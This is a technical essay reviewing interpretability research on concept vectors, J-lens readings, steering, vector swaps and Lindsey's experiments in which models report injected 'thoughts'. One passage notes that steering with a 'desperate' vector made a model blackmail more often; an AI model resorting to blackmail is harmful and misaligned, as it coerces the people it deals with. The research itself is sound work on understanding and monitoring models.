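When the "aquariums" reading rises while a model copies an unrelated sentence, the model may have considered "aquariums" as the next token and then chosen the correct one. It may be preparing to say the word after the sentence. Or it may be using the concept without preparing to say the word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey acknowledges that an intention to write something related to the word could cause the rise. Telling the model to write nothing else makes such an intention less likely but doesn't rule it out.

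The three possibilities lead to different expectations about where and when the reading should be high:

| What the reading tracks | At the last layer | Across the sentence | If the model never says the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate for the next token | High while the word is still a candidate | High where the word could come next | High only if the model rejected the word |
| A word to say later | Can fall to baseline | Need not depend on what can come next | High only if the model dropped the plan |
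| A concept in use | Can fall to baseline | High where the model needs the concept | Can still be high |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear example of a model preparing a word in advance. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, six words before the end. The cases below are harder because the model doesn't say the word.

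### Readings that fade before the last layer

When the Claude 3 models were told to think about a word, the reading for that word was still above baseline at the last layer. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it returned to baseline before the last layer. Lindsey calls the lasting reading a "motor impulse" and the fading one "silent".

The model uses its last-layer activation only to score candidates for the next token, so that activation's component along the "aquariums" vector must either affect those scores or have no effect.

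A word's score can rise a lot while the model remains unlikely to output it. Suppose the correct token has a score of 12 and "aquariums" has a score of 2. If these were the only candidates, the chance of "aquariums" would be 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about 0.005%. Raising its score to 6 would make it more than 50 times as likely, but the chance would still be only about 0.25%. This could explain why readings peaked at the last layers in a replication on 14 open-weight models, even though the models did not output the word.

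Fading was clearest in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the two largest Qwen models in those tests. In some of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, the reading dropped much less near the end, and none of the Tulu models showed fading. The pattern also depends on the word. In Qwen3-14B, the reading for "mirrors" faded while the one for "denim" stayed above baseline, a difference that an average over 50 words can hide.

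Fading doesn't show that a model is using a concept without planning to say the word. A word the model plans to say later could also fade, since the last layer at each token only has to choose the next token. Such plans are plausible here because models told to think about a word often tried to continue after the end of the sentence. Later layers could also have suppressed a word that was a candidate for the next token in the middle layers.

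Another possible explanation is that newer models are more confident about the next token. If the correct token takes up more of the activation in late layers, the activation's cosine with any other concept's vector will fall. To test this, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers to get a next-token prediction from each. For each word, they compared the depth at which its reading fell with the depth at which the correct token became probable.

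Confidence usually rose before the reading fell, as this explanation requires. But the reading did not clearly fall later for words where confidence rose later. The correlation between the two times was weakly positive, and it was significant in only two models, Qwen3-235B and a version of Tulu 3 8B. When confidence was measured by entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability, the correlation was not significant in any model.

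This is a weak test of the explanation, because each word's result is an average over the same 50 sentences. The depth at which confidence rose therefore varied by only 0.5 to 3.8 layers between words, depending on the model, while the depth at which the reading fell varied by 4.5 to 16.4 layers. Since confidence rose at about the same depth for every word, it can't explain much of the difference between words, but it could still be why readings fall at all. Comparing easy and hard tokens within the same sentences would be a better test.

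### When the J-lens switches to the next token

The J-lens shows a similar change in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the token "ook", in the middle of that word, "orange" was the top J-lens token across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token became "edly", which completes the word.

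They also checked how often the top J-lens tokens included the model's actual prediction for the next token, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The rate was near zero in early layers, rose slowly from about layer 38, and jumped after about layer 92. Between these depths, the same J-lens token often stayed at the top across neighbouring positions in the text. In the last layers, this persistence fell towards chance level. Candidates for the next token usually change at each position, so the persistence suggests that the middle layers also represent something that lasts longer, such as a topic or a word planned for later.

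The middle layers still contain some next-token predictions, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They say that they chose the late boundary after looking at the data and have no principled way to distinguish preparation for output from other representations. A reading from a middle layer could therefore reflect a prediction of the next word.

To classify SAE latents, they looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly and counted how often the next token was among the ten tokens that the J-lens associated most strongly with that latent. If this happened more than 10% of the time, they classified it as an output latent. One latent outside this class had "limits" and "limit" among its top tokens but was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to say "limit". The rule can identify preparation for the next token, but it could miss a latent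 that prepares a word for later in the sentence.

### Where the word could come next

Lindsey saw readings spike on particular tokens in Opus 4.1 but found no obvious pattern among them. The person who repeated the experiment in Gemma 3 27B found that readings were highest on words such as "the", "of" and "in", where the concept's own word could plausibly come next.

On average over 35 words, readings at layer 41 rose most where the concept's word could come next. In one of the sentences, "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the word "blood" could follow "They watched the" but could hardly follow "They watched the sunset". The difference between "think" and "don't think" was also largest at positions where the word could come next, and SAE latents selected for the concept were most active in the same kinds of places.

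This pattern favours a suppressed candidate. After "the", Gemma has to choose a noun, and the instruction may make "blood" a stronger candidate even though Gemma then copies "sunset". If Gemma were only holding the concept in mind, there would be no obvious reason for the reading to depend on whether a noun could come next. The correct copying isn't strong evidence against a suppressed candidate, because the analysis left out the trials in which Gemma wrote the concept into the sentence.

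The vectors came from activations over the concept's word itself, so the position pattern can't result from extracting them just before the model talks about the concept. The pattern suggests that Gemma uses similar directions for a word it has just read and a word it might write next.

The cosine could also be higher on words such as "the" because they have little content of their own. Suppose the instruction adds a concept component of length 1 to two activations. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to it and has length 5, the cosine is 0.20. If the rest has length 10, the cosine is 0.10. Subtracting the reading for a prompt that doesn't mention the concept would not remove this difference. Hollowell found that even random directions often peak on function words, numerals and punctuation, which is a reason to take this explanation seriously.

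A better test would compare different concepts on the same token. The word "volcano" can follow "a", but "aquariums" can't. If readings track candidates for the next token, the instruction should raise the "volcano" reading more than the "aquariums" reading at "a", with a smaller difference at "the", which can precede either word. The fact that "a" carries little meaning couldn't explain this result, because both readings would come from the same position. Researchers could also check whether the reading rises with the probability that the model assigns to the concept's word as the next token.

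The J-lens example doesn't fit the Gemma pattern. The name of a fruit can't follow "ook" in "crookedly", yet "orange" was the top token there in many layers. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for both appeared at "ook", but neither appeared at "on", where a noun could have followed. These are only two positions in one sentence, and the J-lens includes words the model might say later. Claude may also behave differently from Gemma. Applying both methods to every token in the same model would show whether the disagreement is real.

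There is broader evidence that models represent possible text they do not write. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained a separate network to compress groups of activations into a small set of codes. They measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. They found that models' activations retained information about correct continuations that the models did not output.

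Activations contained information about tokens beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but the information was concentrated near the next token when the task depended mainly on local syntax. Copying a sentence probably requires little looking ahead, which would fit the Gemma result. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure averages over many texts, and they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their results make it plausible that some readings are rejected candidates, but do not show that a particular "blood" reading is one.

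### Properties that guide an answer without appearing in the J-lens

A concept can also guide a model's output when the J-lens doesn't show its name. Gurnee and colleagues compared a question about the next word with a question about the property itself for each of six properties. These were part of speech, tense, dialect, register, tone and whether an upcoming clause was singular or plural.

The property's name appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens at several positions in the passage when the question asked for the property, but at few or no positions when it asked for the next word. The predicted words still fitted the property in every case. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", so information about the spelling must have influenced its answer even though the J-lens didn't show the name of the dialect.

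The model might not need a general concept of British English to do this, since other British spellings in the passage could directly make "colour" more likely. The evidence for a general representation is better for tense. Gurnee and colleagues found that a tense probe with its J-space component removed read about six standard deviations higher for past-tense sentences, but the token "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. A low J-lens reading is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent or use a property.

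The naming question doesn't separate using a concept from planning to say its name, because the model does both. A test with line lengths separates them better. Across eleven passages, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the text, to give the length of its lines in characters, or to give only the first letter of that number. In one passage, the model gave the length as 46:

| Task | Model's answer | Numbers among the top three J-lens tokens |
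|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | More text, with line breaks at about the right length | At no position |
| Give the line length | "46" | At 20 positions |
| Give the first letter of the line length | "F" | At more than 20 positions |

Numbers were more common in the J-lens readings when the model answered "F", without writing a number, than when it answered "46". If the J-lens only showed words the model was going to say, numbers should have been most common when it answered "46". The best explanation is that the model needed the number to find the letter. Since the letter depends on how "forty" is spelled, the model probably needed the word as well as the quantity.

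The J-lens can also show a concept that the model's current task doesn't depend on. When a model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens, but swapping it for "French" did not change the language of the continuation.

### Arithmetic during copying

The silent calculation of 3² − 2 that Gurnee and colleagues observed is further evidence that readings don't only track the next word. "Nine" and "seven" reached the top of the J-lens at "ook", where neither is a plausible continuation, before "edly" replaced them in the final layers. "Nine" is only an intermediate step, so the model would have little reason to say it unless it were going to write out its working.

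"Seven" is more ambiguous. The model might be keeping the answer ready to say in case someone asks for it. The token "answer" also appeared in the J-lens, which fits this explanation. But a model that only prepared a final answer would not need to represent "nine" as a separate step.

The same order appears when the model has to give an answer. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the J-lens at about layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. The numbers appeared in the order needed for the calculation, though the model output neither 21 nor 42.

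The J-lens also shows words that are neither steps in a calculation nor likely parts of the answer. In a test with 40 concepts, Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway. A word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. These words never appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. The model copied every sentence correctly, so it didn't write any of these words.

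One interpretation is that the model detected its failure to suppress the concept. However, the test doesn't show that this failure caused "damn" to appear, because the instruction not to think about something may itself evoke the idea of failure. The result shows that a J-lens reading can be high for a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the model's answer. The base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed the two kinds of word in only 17% and 30% of trials.

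### What a lens based on speech can show

These examples count against a simple next-word account, but they can't show that J-lens readings are independent of speech, because a word's J-lens vector is by definition connected to output.

The method also doesn't easily distinguish a word the model might say now from one it might say later. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version that counts only effects on the next token and another that counts only effects on later predictions. Their main results were similar across the versions they tried. This may mean that models use similar directions for saying a word now and saying it later.

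A direction can make a model readier to say a word on average without being a plan to say it in a particular context. Suppose a direction raises the score for "orange" by 2 in one context out of five and has no effect in the other four. The average effect is 0.4, so the J-lens can associate the direction with "orange". If the direction is active while the model copies a sentence, the reading alone doesn't show whether the direction is raising the score for "orange" there.

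Researchers could examine the effect in the actual prompt instead of relying on the average. Let *δ* be a small change along the "orange" direction at token *s* and layer *ℓ*, and let *U* be the row of the unembedding that gives the score for "orange". The change in that score at the same or a later token *u* is approximately

$$\Delta_u \approx U_{\text{orange}} \cdot \left(\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{u}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{s}}\,\delta\right)$$

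If the score rises at token *s*, the direction is helping to make "orange" a candidate for the next token. If it rises only at later tokens, including the point where the reply ends, the direction is helping the model prepare to say the word later. If it rises at none of these tokens but the change affects an answer that depends on oranges, the model is using the concept without preparing to say its name. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a full test would also have to let the model continue beyond the copied sentence.

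The same representation can prepare a model to say a word and help it use the concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, because a model acts by producing tokens, it may be convenient to represent intermediate results in a form close to words. In the first-letter task, the representation of "forty" could make the model ready to say the word and also help it find the letter "F". If so, evidence that the model is ready to say "forty" would be compatible with it also using the concept.

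## What happens when the vector is added, removed or swapped

If a model uses its representation of "forty" to find the letter "F", changing that representation should change the letter. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. When asked for the length of the lines, the model answered "65" instead of "46". When asked for the number's first letter, it answered "S" instead of "F". But when the model continued the text, its line breaks didn't change, so it was probably tracking line length in some other form.

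### What each intervention can establish

Adding a vector to a model's activations, called steering, shows that moving them in that direction can have an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common. But they chose how much to add, and the activations may rarely move that far in that direction without steering.

Removing a vector tests whether the model relied on it. If performance falls more than it does when equally large components are removed along random directions, the model probably relied on the vector or on something that overlaps with it. If performance doesn't fall, the model may still have been using the concept. It may store a second copy along another direction or recompute the concept in a later layer.

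A swap takes out one concept and puts another in its place. This predicts a particular wrong answer, which general damage to the model would rarely produce. Suppose an activation is (4, 1, 3), and the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", so the swap changes it to (1, 4, 3). Real vectors overlap, so Gurnee and colleagues solve for the two amounts together:

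$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(c' - c)$$

Here *V* has the two vectors as its columns, *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, *c* contains the two amounts, and *c*′ contains those amounts swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same.

None of these tests shows that ordinary readings track what the model uses. Suppose a concept vector *v* is the sum of two perpendicular parts, *p* and *r*, and later layers respond only to *p*. The reading is then

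$$h \cdot v = h \cdot p + h \cdot r$$

Adding or removing *v* affects the model's behaviour because it changes the activation along *p*. In ordinary text, though, the reading also varies with *h · r*, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. If *r* is much longer than *p*, most of the variation in the reading may be unrelated to anything the model uses.

### The small part of the vector that changes the answer

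*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar split. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with the "Tell me about" recipe and divided each one into a J-space part, which is the combination of 16 J-lens vectors that best approximates it, and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for the 6% to 7% of the vector's variance (its squared length) mentioned earlier.

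They then told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. Just before the model answered, the J-lens might show "soccer". They swapped the model's choice for another item, such as rugby, that was not among its ten most likely answers, and checked whether the new item reached the top five. They did this for 14 categories and made every change the same size.

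Swapping along the J-space parts of the concept vectors succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves. Swapping along the remainders succeeded in only 5%, and that small effect disappeared when the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an unmodified run. The remainders had apparently worked only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked the model to report a concept they had placed in it.

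A small part can matter so much partly because later computation amplifies it. In the middle layers, the next layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions.

The result is partly built into the method, since the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on a model's output, and this test counts which word the model outputs. Matching the sizes also favors the J-space part. Its length is only about a quarter of the concept vector's (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so scaling it to the size of the whole vector makes it about four times as long as usual. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of equally large changes, not each part's share of an ordinary concept vector's effect. The clamping result is better evidence that the remainder influences the answer through the J-space.

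These proportions matter for a cosine taken with the whole vector. Suppose an activation has length 5 and contains one copy of a concept vector of length 1, with everything else perpendicular to it. The cosine is 0.20. If the J-space part accounts for 6.5% of the vector's squared length, the contributions are

$$0.20 = \underbrace{0.013}_{\text{J-space part}} + \underbrace{0.187}_{\text{remainder}}$$

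| Change to the activation | Cosine with the whole vector |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Remove the J-space part | 0.19 |
| Remove the remainder | 0.01 |
| Triple the J-space part | About 0.22 |

Removing the part that matters most for naming the concept hardly changes the reading, while removing the other part brings it close to zero. An "aquariums" reading can therefore be high when the model can't say that it has aquariums in mind, and close to zero when it can.

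The cosine could still be a useful indicator if the J-space part and the rest of the representation normally rise and fall together, as they probably do when a text is about aquariums. But instructions may change one much more than the other. Telling a model to imagine that JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the J-lens but barely changed the output of a probe for the rest of the representation. In the copying experiments, the cosine could therefore rise only slightly even if the J-space part rose a lot.

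### Swapping a step the model never writes

Two-step questions are a less circular test because the swapped word is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer changed to "6".

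They repeated this with 50 such questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

For another 90 questions, they built a vector for each unspoken step without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same thing through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the steps. The J-space part made up about 10% to 15% of the variance of these vectors. Swapping along it produced the implied answer in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for J-lens vectors. Swapping along the remainder produced it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they clamped the J-space. The remainder has a noticeably larger effect here than in the naming test, but most of that effect still passes through the J-space.

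Simpler explanations are possible. The vector for "France" might overlap with the one for "Paris", so that swapping France also swaps part of the answer. Or the model could detect something generally French, separately detect that the question asks for a capital, and add the two together to get "Paris", without reasoning in steps.

If either of the simpler explanations were right, swapping the step and swapping the answer should work at similar depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. This is good evidence against both explanations on average, but either could still hold for some questions. When other researchers reproduced the J-lens in Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the step in some of the prompts they examined.

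Arithmetic excludes them more clearly. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can go from 21 to 42 to 49. Gurnee and colleagues put 63 in place of different steps in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Answer it should produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became much more likely |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became much more likely |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the answer |

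The effect of the vector for 63 depended on which calculations remained. If the vector simply contained an answer, it should have favoured the same answer in both places. Swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

Adding ordinary difference-of-averages vectors confirms the order of the steps. In Opus 4.5, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts where a step had a different value, subtracted the average from prompts where it had its true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer at around layer 71 out of 100, changing 42 at around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens showed each number at these same depths, so the result doesn't depend on the J-lens.

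Two other swaps are hard to explain by overlap with the answer. In the couplet that ended in "the coming fight", swapping the planned word "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the plan must also have influenced the word before the rhyme. In the other test, the model had to choose A or B, repeating its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switching if it had made it sad. Both strategies were in the prompt, but mainly the appropriate one appeared in the J-lens. Swapping its vector for the other strategy's reversed the choice, whichever strategy was appropriate.

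The evidence from translation is weaker. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The model may have found the concept in English and then translated it. But English and Chinese words with the same meaning may have overlapping vectors, in which case the swap would also change the Chinese word directly. English words could also rank highly in the J-lens merely because their vectors tend to be longer.

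If a researcher steers a model while it writes a long answer, the vector may change an early word, and the model may then respond to that word rather than directly to the vector. Most of these tests avoid this problem because they measure only the next token. It is more likely to arise in the blackmail experiments with emotion vectors than in the test with a question about a spider's legs.

### When the same reading has different uses

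Swaps also show that the same J-lens reading can accompany different uses of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
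| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage or looking for a change of language. Swapping the vector changed the answer on essentially every trial in the first two tasks, but rarely in the other two. You could not tell from the J-lens reading for "Spanish" alone which tasks depended on the vector.

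A vector's effect can also depend on the layer. In another test, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country these suggest or a different one. After the "France" J-lens vector was removed from layers 38 to 54, the model could still name France. But when the task was to avoid France, the model became roughly five times as likely to say it. Removing an equal amount of another country's vector had a much smaller effect. In layers 75 to 92, removing "France" made the model less likely to say the word in either task. This suggests that the earlier representation helps the model keep track of what to avoid, while the later one has more to do with preparing to say the word.

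Within one kind of task, readings give some indication of whether the model is using a concept. Gurnee and colleagues put the same concept into several questions, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap in each. The answer implied by the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps were more likely to work if the original concept's J-lens vector had a high cosine with the activations before the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries, which had the highest cosines, and none of 48 succeeded for number words, which had the lowest.

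The cosine could predict whether a swap succeeds because it measures how much the model relies on the concept. Or the J-lens vector for a number word may poorly match how the model stores the number. In that case, a low cosine and a failed swap would both result from a bad vector, and the model might still be using the number.

Removing several directions at once suggests which tasks rely most on the J-space. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for likely next tokens. In the strongest version, accuracy fell to almost zero on two-step questions but was essentially unchanged on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text. A model can evidently judge that a review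 is positive without these directions, so a high J-lens reading for "positive" need not show how it reached that judgement.

### Why detection and steering favour different directions

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best changes it, even when a model stores the concept along a single line. Suppose a researcher has activations for texts that express a concept and texts that don't, and let Δμ be the difference between the two groups' average activations. If the researcher reads the activations along a direction *w* of length 1, the gap between the groups' average readings is *w* · Δμ. This gap is largest when *w* points along Δμ, which is the usual concept vector.

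A large gap isn't enough for accurate detection, since readings may also vary widely among texts of the same group. Let Σ be the covariance within the groups, a table that records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The variance of the reading within a group is *w*ᵀΣ*w*. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises the squared gap divided by this variance:

$$F(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

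At the maximum, the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w}{w \cdot \Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu$$

The fraction is a single number and doesn't affect the direction. The solution is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation reflects both desperation and the length of the text, while the second reflects only length. Desperate texts average 1 higher on the first number and the same on the second, so Δμ is (1, 0). If both numbers have a variance of 1.1 within each group and a covariance of 1, the Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1.1, −1). It subtracts the second number to cancel the effect of length. If the readings are normally distributed, using the Fisher discriminant instead of Δμ raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.95.

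Adding the discriminant to an activation is a less efficient way to increase desperation. Adding it at length 1 raises the first number by 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. Much of the change therefore makes the text look shorter, which doesn't increase desperation, even though the second number is useful for detecting desperation.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from ones with a strong adjustment of this kind to the mean difference:

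$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

*I* is the identity matrix. A smaller λ adjusts more strongly for variation within the groups, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Because they had fewer texts than dimensions, a very small λ gives the part of the mean difference that lies outside the directions in which texts of the same group differ, rather than the Fisher discriminant. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A stronger push has larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at strengths that had the same average effect on next-token predictions for neutral sentences.

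In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best with λ at one to three times the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ at 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker then tried ten depths in each model. They had predicted that the best steering direction would lie closer to the mean difference than the best detecting direction, and it did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

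How much this matters for steering depends on the concept:

| Direction | Truthfulness: effect relative to the mean difference | Sentiment: effect relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best for detection | 21% to 64% | 99% to 111% |
| Best for steering, tested on new data | 101% to 110% | 127% to 156% |
| Best for steering, with matched texts | 104% to 187% | 99% to 131% |

In the main experiment, the best direction for detecting sentiment steered as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than both. This apparent exception came from a setup that read sentiment from the first 120 words of a review but steered on a prompt containing only 24. When the same prompt was used for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 187% for truthfulness comes from Gemma, where removing an instruction from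 the prompt greatly weakened the mean difference. The best detecting and steering directions remained separate in all six combinations with matched texts, so their separation is a more reliable result than the size of any advantage.

A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. With λ equal to the average variance, the direction's cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only movement along the mean difference affects behaviour, and adjusted for how hard they could push in each direction. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, but were consistently too low in Gemma.

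The "aquariums" vector is a difference of averages, so it comes from the end of the range that is better for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment, vectors of this type could steer well but still be mediocre detectors, in the worst case not far above chance. This evidence covers only two concepts, and Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detecting directions from a formula, whereas most researchers train probes.

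One of Gurnee and colleagues' methods shows that the separation isn't strict. To get vectors for words of several tokens, they averaged activations over passages leading up to a word, subtracted the average for other words and applied nearly the same adjustment as the Fisher discriminant. Swapping the resulting vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. For single-token words, swaps with these vectors worked about as well as swaps with J-lens vectors. The vectors come from the moment before the model says a word, which may make them unusually good for writing to the model's activations.

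### Why steering can fail

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why adding a vector may do little even if it represents the right concept. They represent a concept by a set of words and ask how adding a vector *v* changes the total probability *P* of those words. For a small change,

$$\Delta P \approx \sigma(Jv)\;\sqrt{P(1-P)}\;\,\mathrm{corr}(r, Jv)$$

Here *J* is a Jacobian like the one used in the J-lens, but for a single context, so *Jv* is the change in every token's score. The list *r* has a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviation σ and the correlation give more weight to likely tokens.

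Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, alignment and responsiveness. Capacity is how much the vector changes the scores. Alignment is whether it raises the scores of the concept's words in particular. Responsiveness depends on *P*, the probability those words already have. It is 0.5 when *P* is 0.5 but 0.01 when *P* is 0.0001, so with the same capacity and alignment, the vector has a fiftieth of the effect. A model copying a sentence about a clock gives "aquariums" almost no probability, so adding the vector may change little, whatever the vector represents.

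In tests of 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced a vector's effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. The output was sensitive mainly to a set of directions equivalent to about 1% of the activation's dimensions, and this set varied with the context, so no fixed vector can be equally effective in every context.

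Differences of averages had 26% more capacity than ordinary probes, which agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results. But when Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Researchers can apparently find a direction that works fairly well for both steering and detection if they use a method that selects for both.

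### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose the output depends only on the first two numbers of an activation. Adding (2, 1, 2) then has the same effect as adding (2, 1, −5), although the cosine between them is −0.30. Reading the activation (4, 1, 3) with a dot product gives 15 for the first vector and −6 for the second. No steering experiment could determine which vector to use for reading.

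Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. If small changes along a direction *n* leave the output unchanged, then *Jn* = 0 and

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

Any multiple of *n* would work, so infinitely many vectors steer in the same way, at least when the changes are small enough for the approximation to hold.

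Researchers compared two kinds of vector for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One kind was the difference between average activations, and the other was a direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Classifiers nevertheless gave similar trait scores to the texts generated with each kind, with average differences of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the original vector typically changed the scores by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

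These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the proof does. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much, which is a real possibility when two vectors point in partly opposite directions. In a separate test that included other kinds of prompts, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind.

The outputs were also far from identical. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction of the same length changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as adding the original vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this change was only 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. But geometry alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while two unrelated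 vectors of length 1 are √2 apart. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so they are better evidence that the model is less sensitive to the added directions.

The experiments show that a trait score is too coarse to identify a vector. Many changes to a "politeness" vector leave the measured politeness of the text almost the same but alter what the model writes in other ways. Swaps with one correct outcome, such as an answer changing from 8 legs to 6, are a stricter test, but they also constrain only the parts of a vector that affect the answer. The rest of the vector, which accounts for most of its cosine with an activation, could change a great deal without affecting the result.

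## Whether models can report a concept placed in them

Asking a model to name a concept placed in it is a strict test because only one answer is correct. If researchers add the "aquariums" vector to a model's activations and the model then reports having aquariums in mind, instead of trumpets or milk, the vector seems to represent aquariums to the model as well as to the researchers. Self-report could therefore be an independent check on a concept vector, although the vector might simply make the model say "aquariums".

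### Lindsey's injection experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey took one of 50 vectors made with the "Tell me about" recipe and added it from just before the question until the end of the answer.

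An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best of the nine models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials.

Lindsey asks about detection first because a model can name a concept without recognising anything about its own state. Asked what it is thinking about, a model might begin "I am thinking about", and the added vector could then produce a correct answer just by making "love" the most likely next word. Detection is a yes-or-no question, which saying "love" doesn't answer. To say yes on injection trials and no on the others, the model needs some signal that its state is unusual before it names anything.

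Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. To see whether the vectors make the model say yes to everything, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the vectors didn't make it say yes. The model might also claim a detection because that is the easiest way to start talking about the concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

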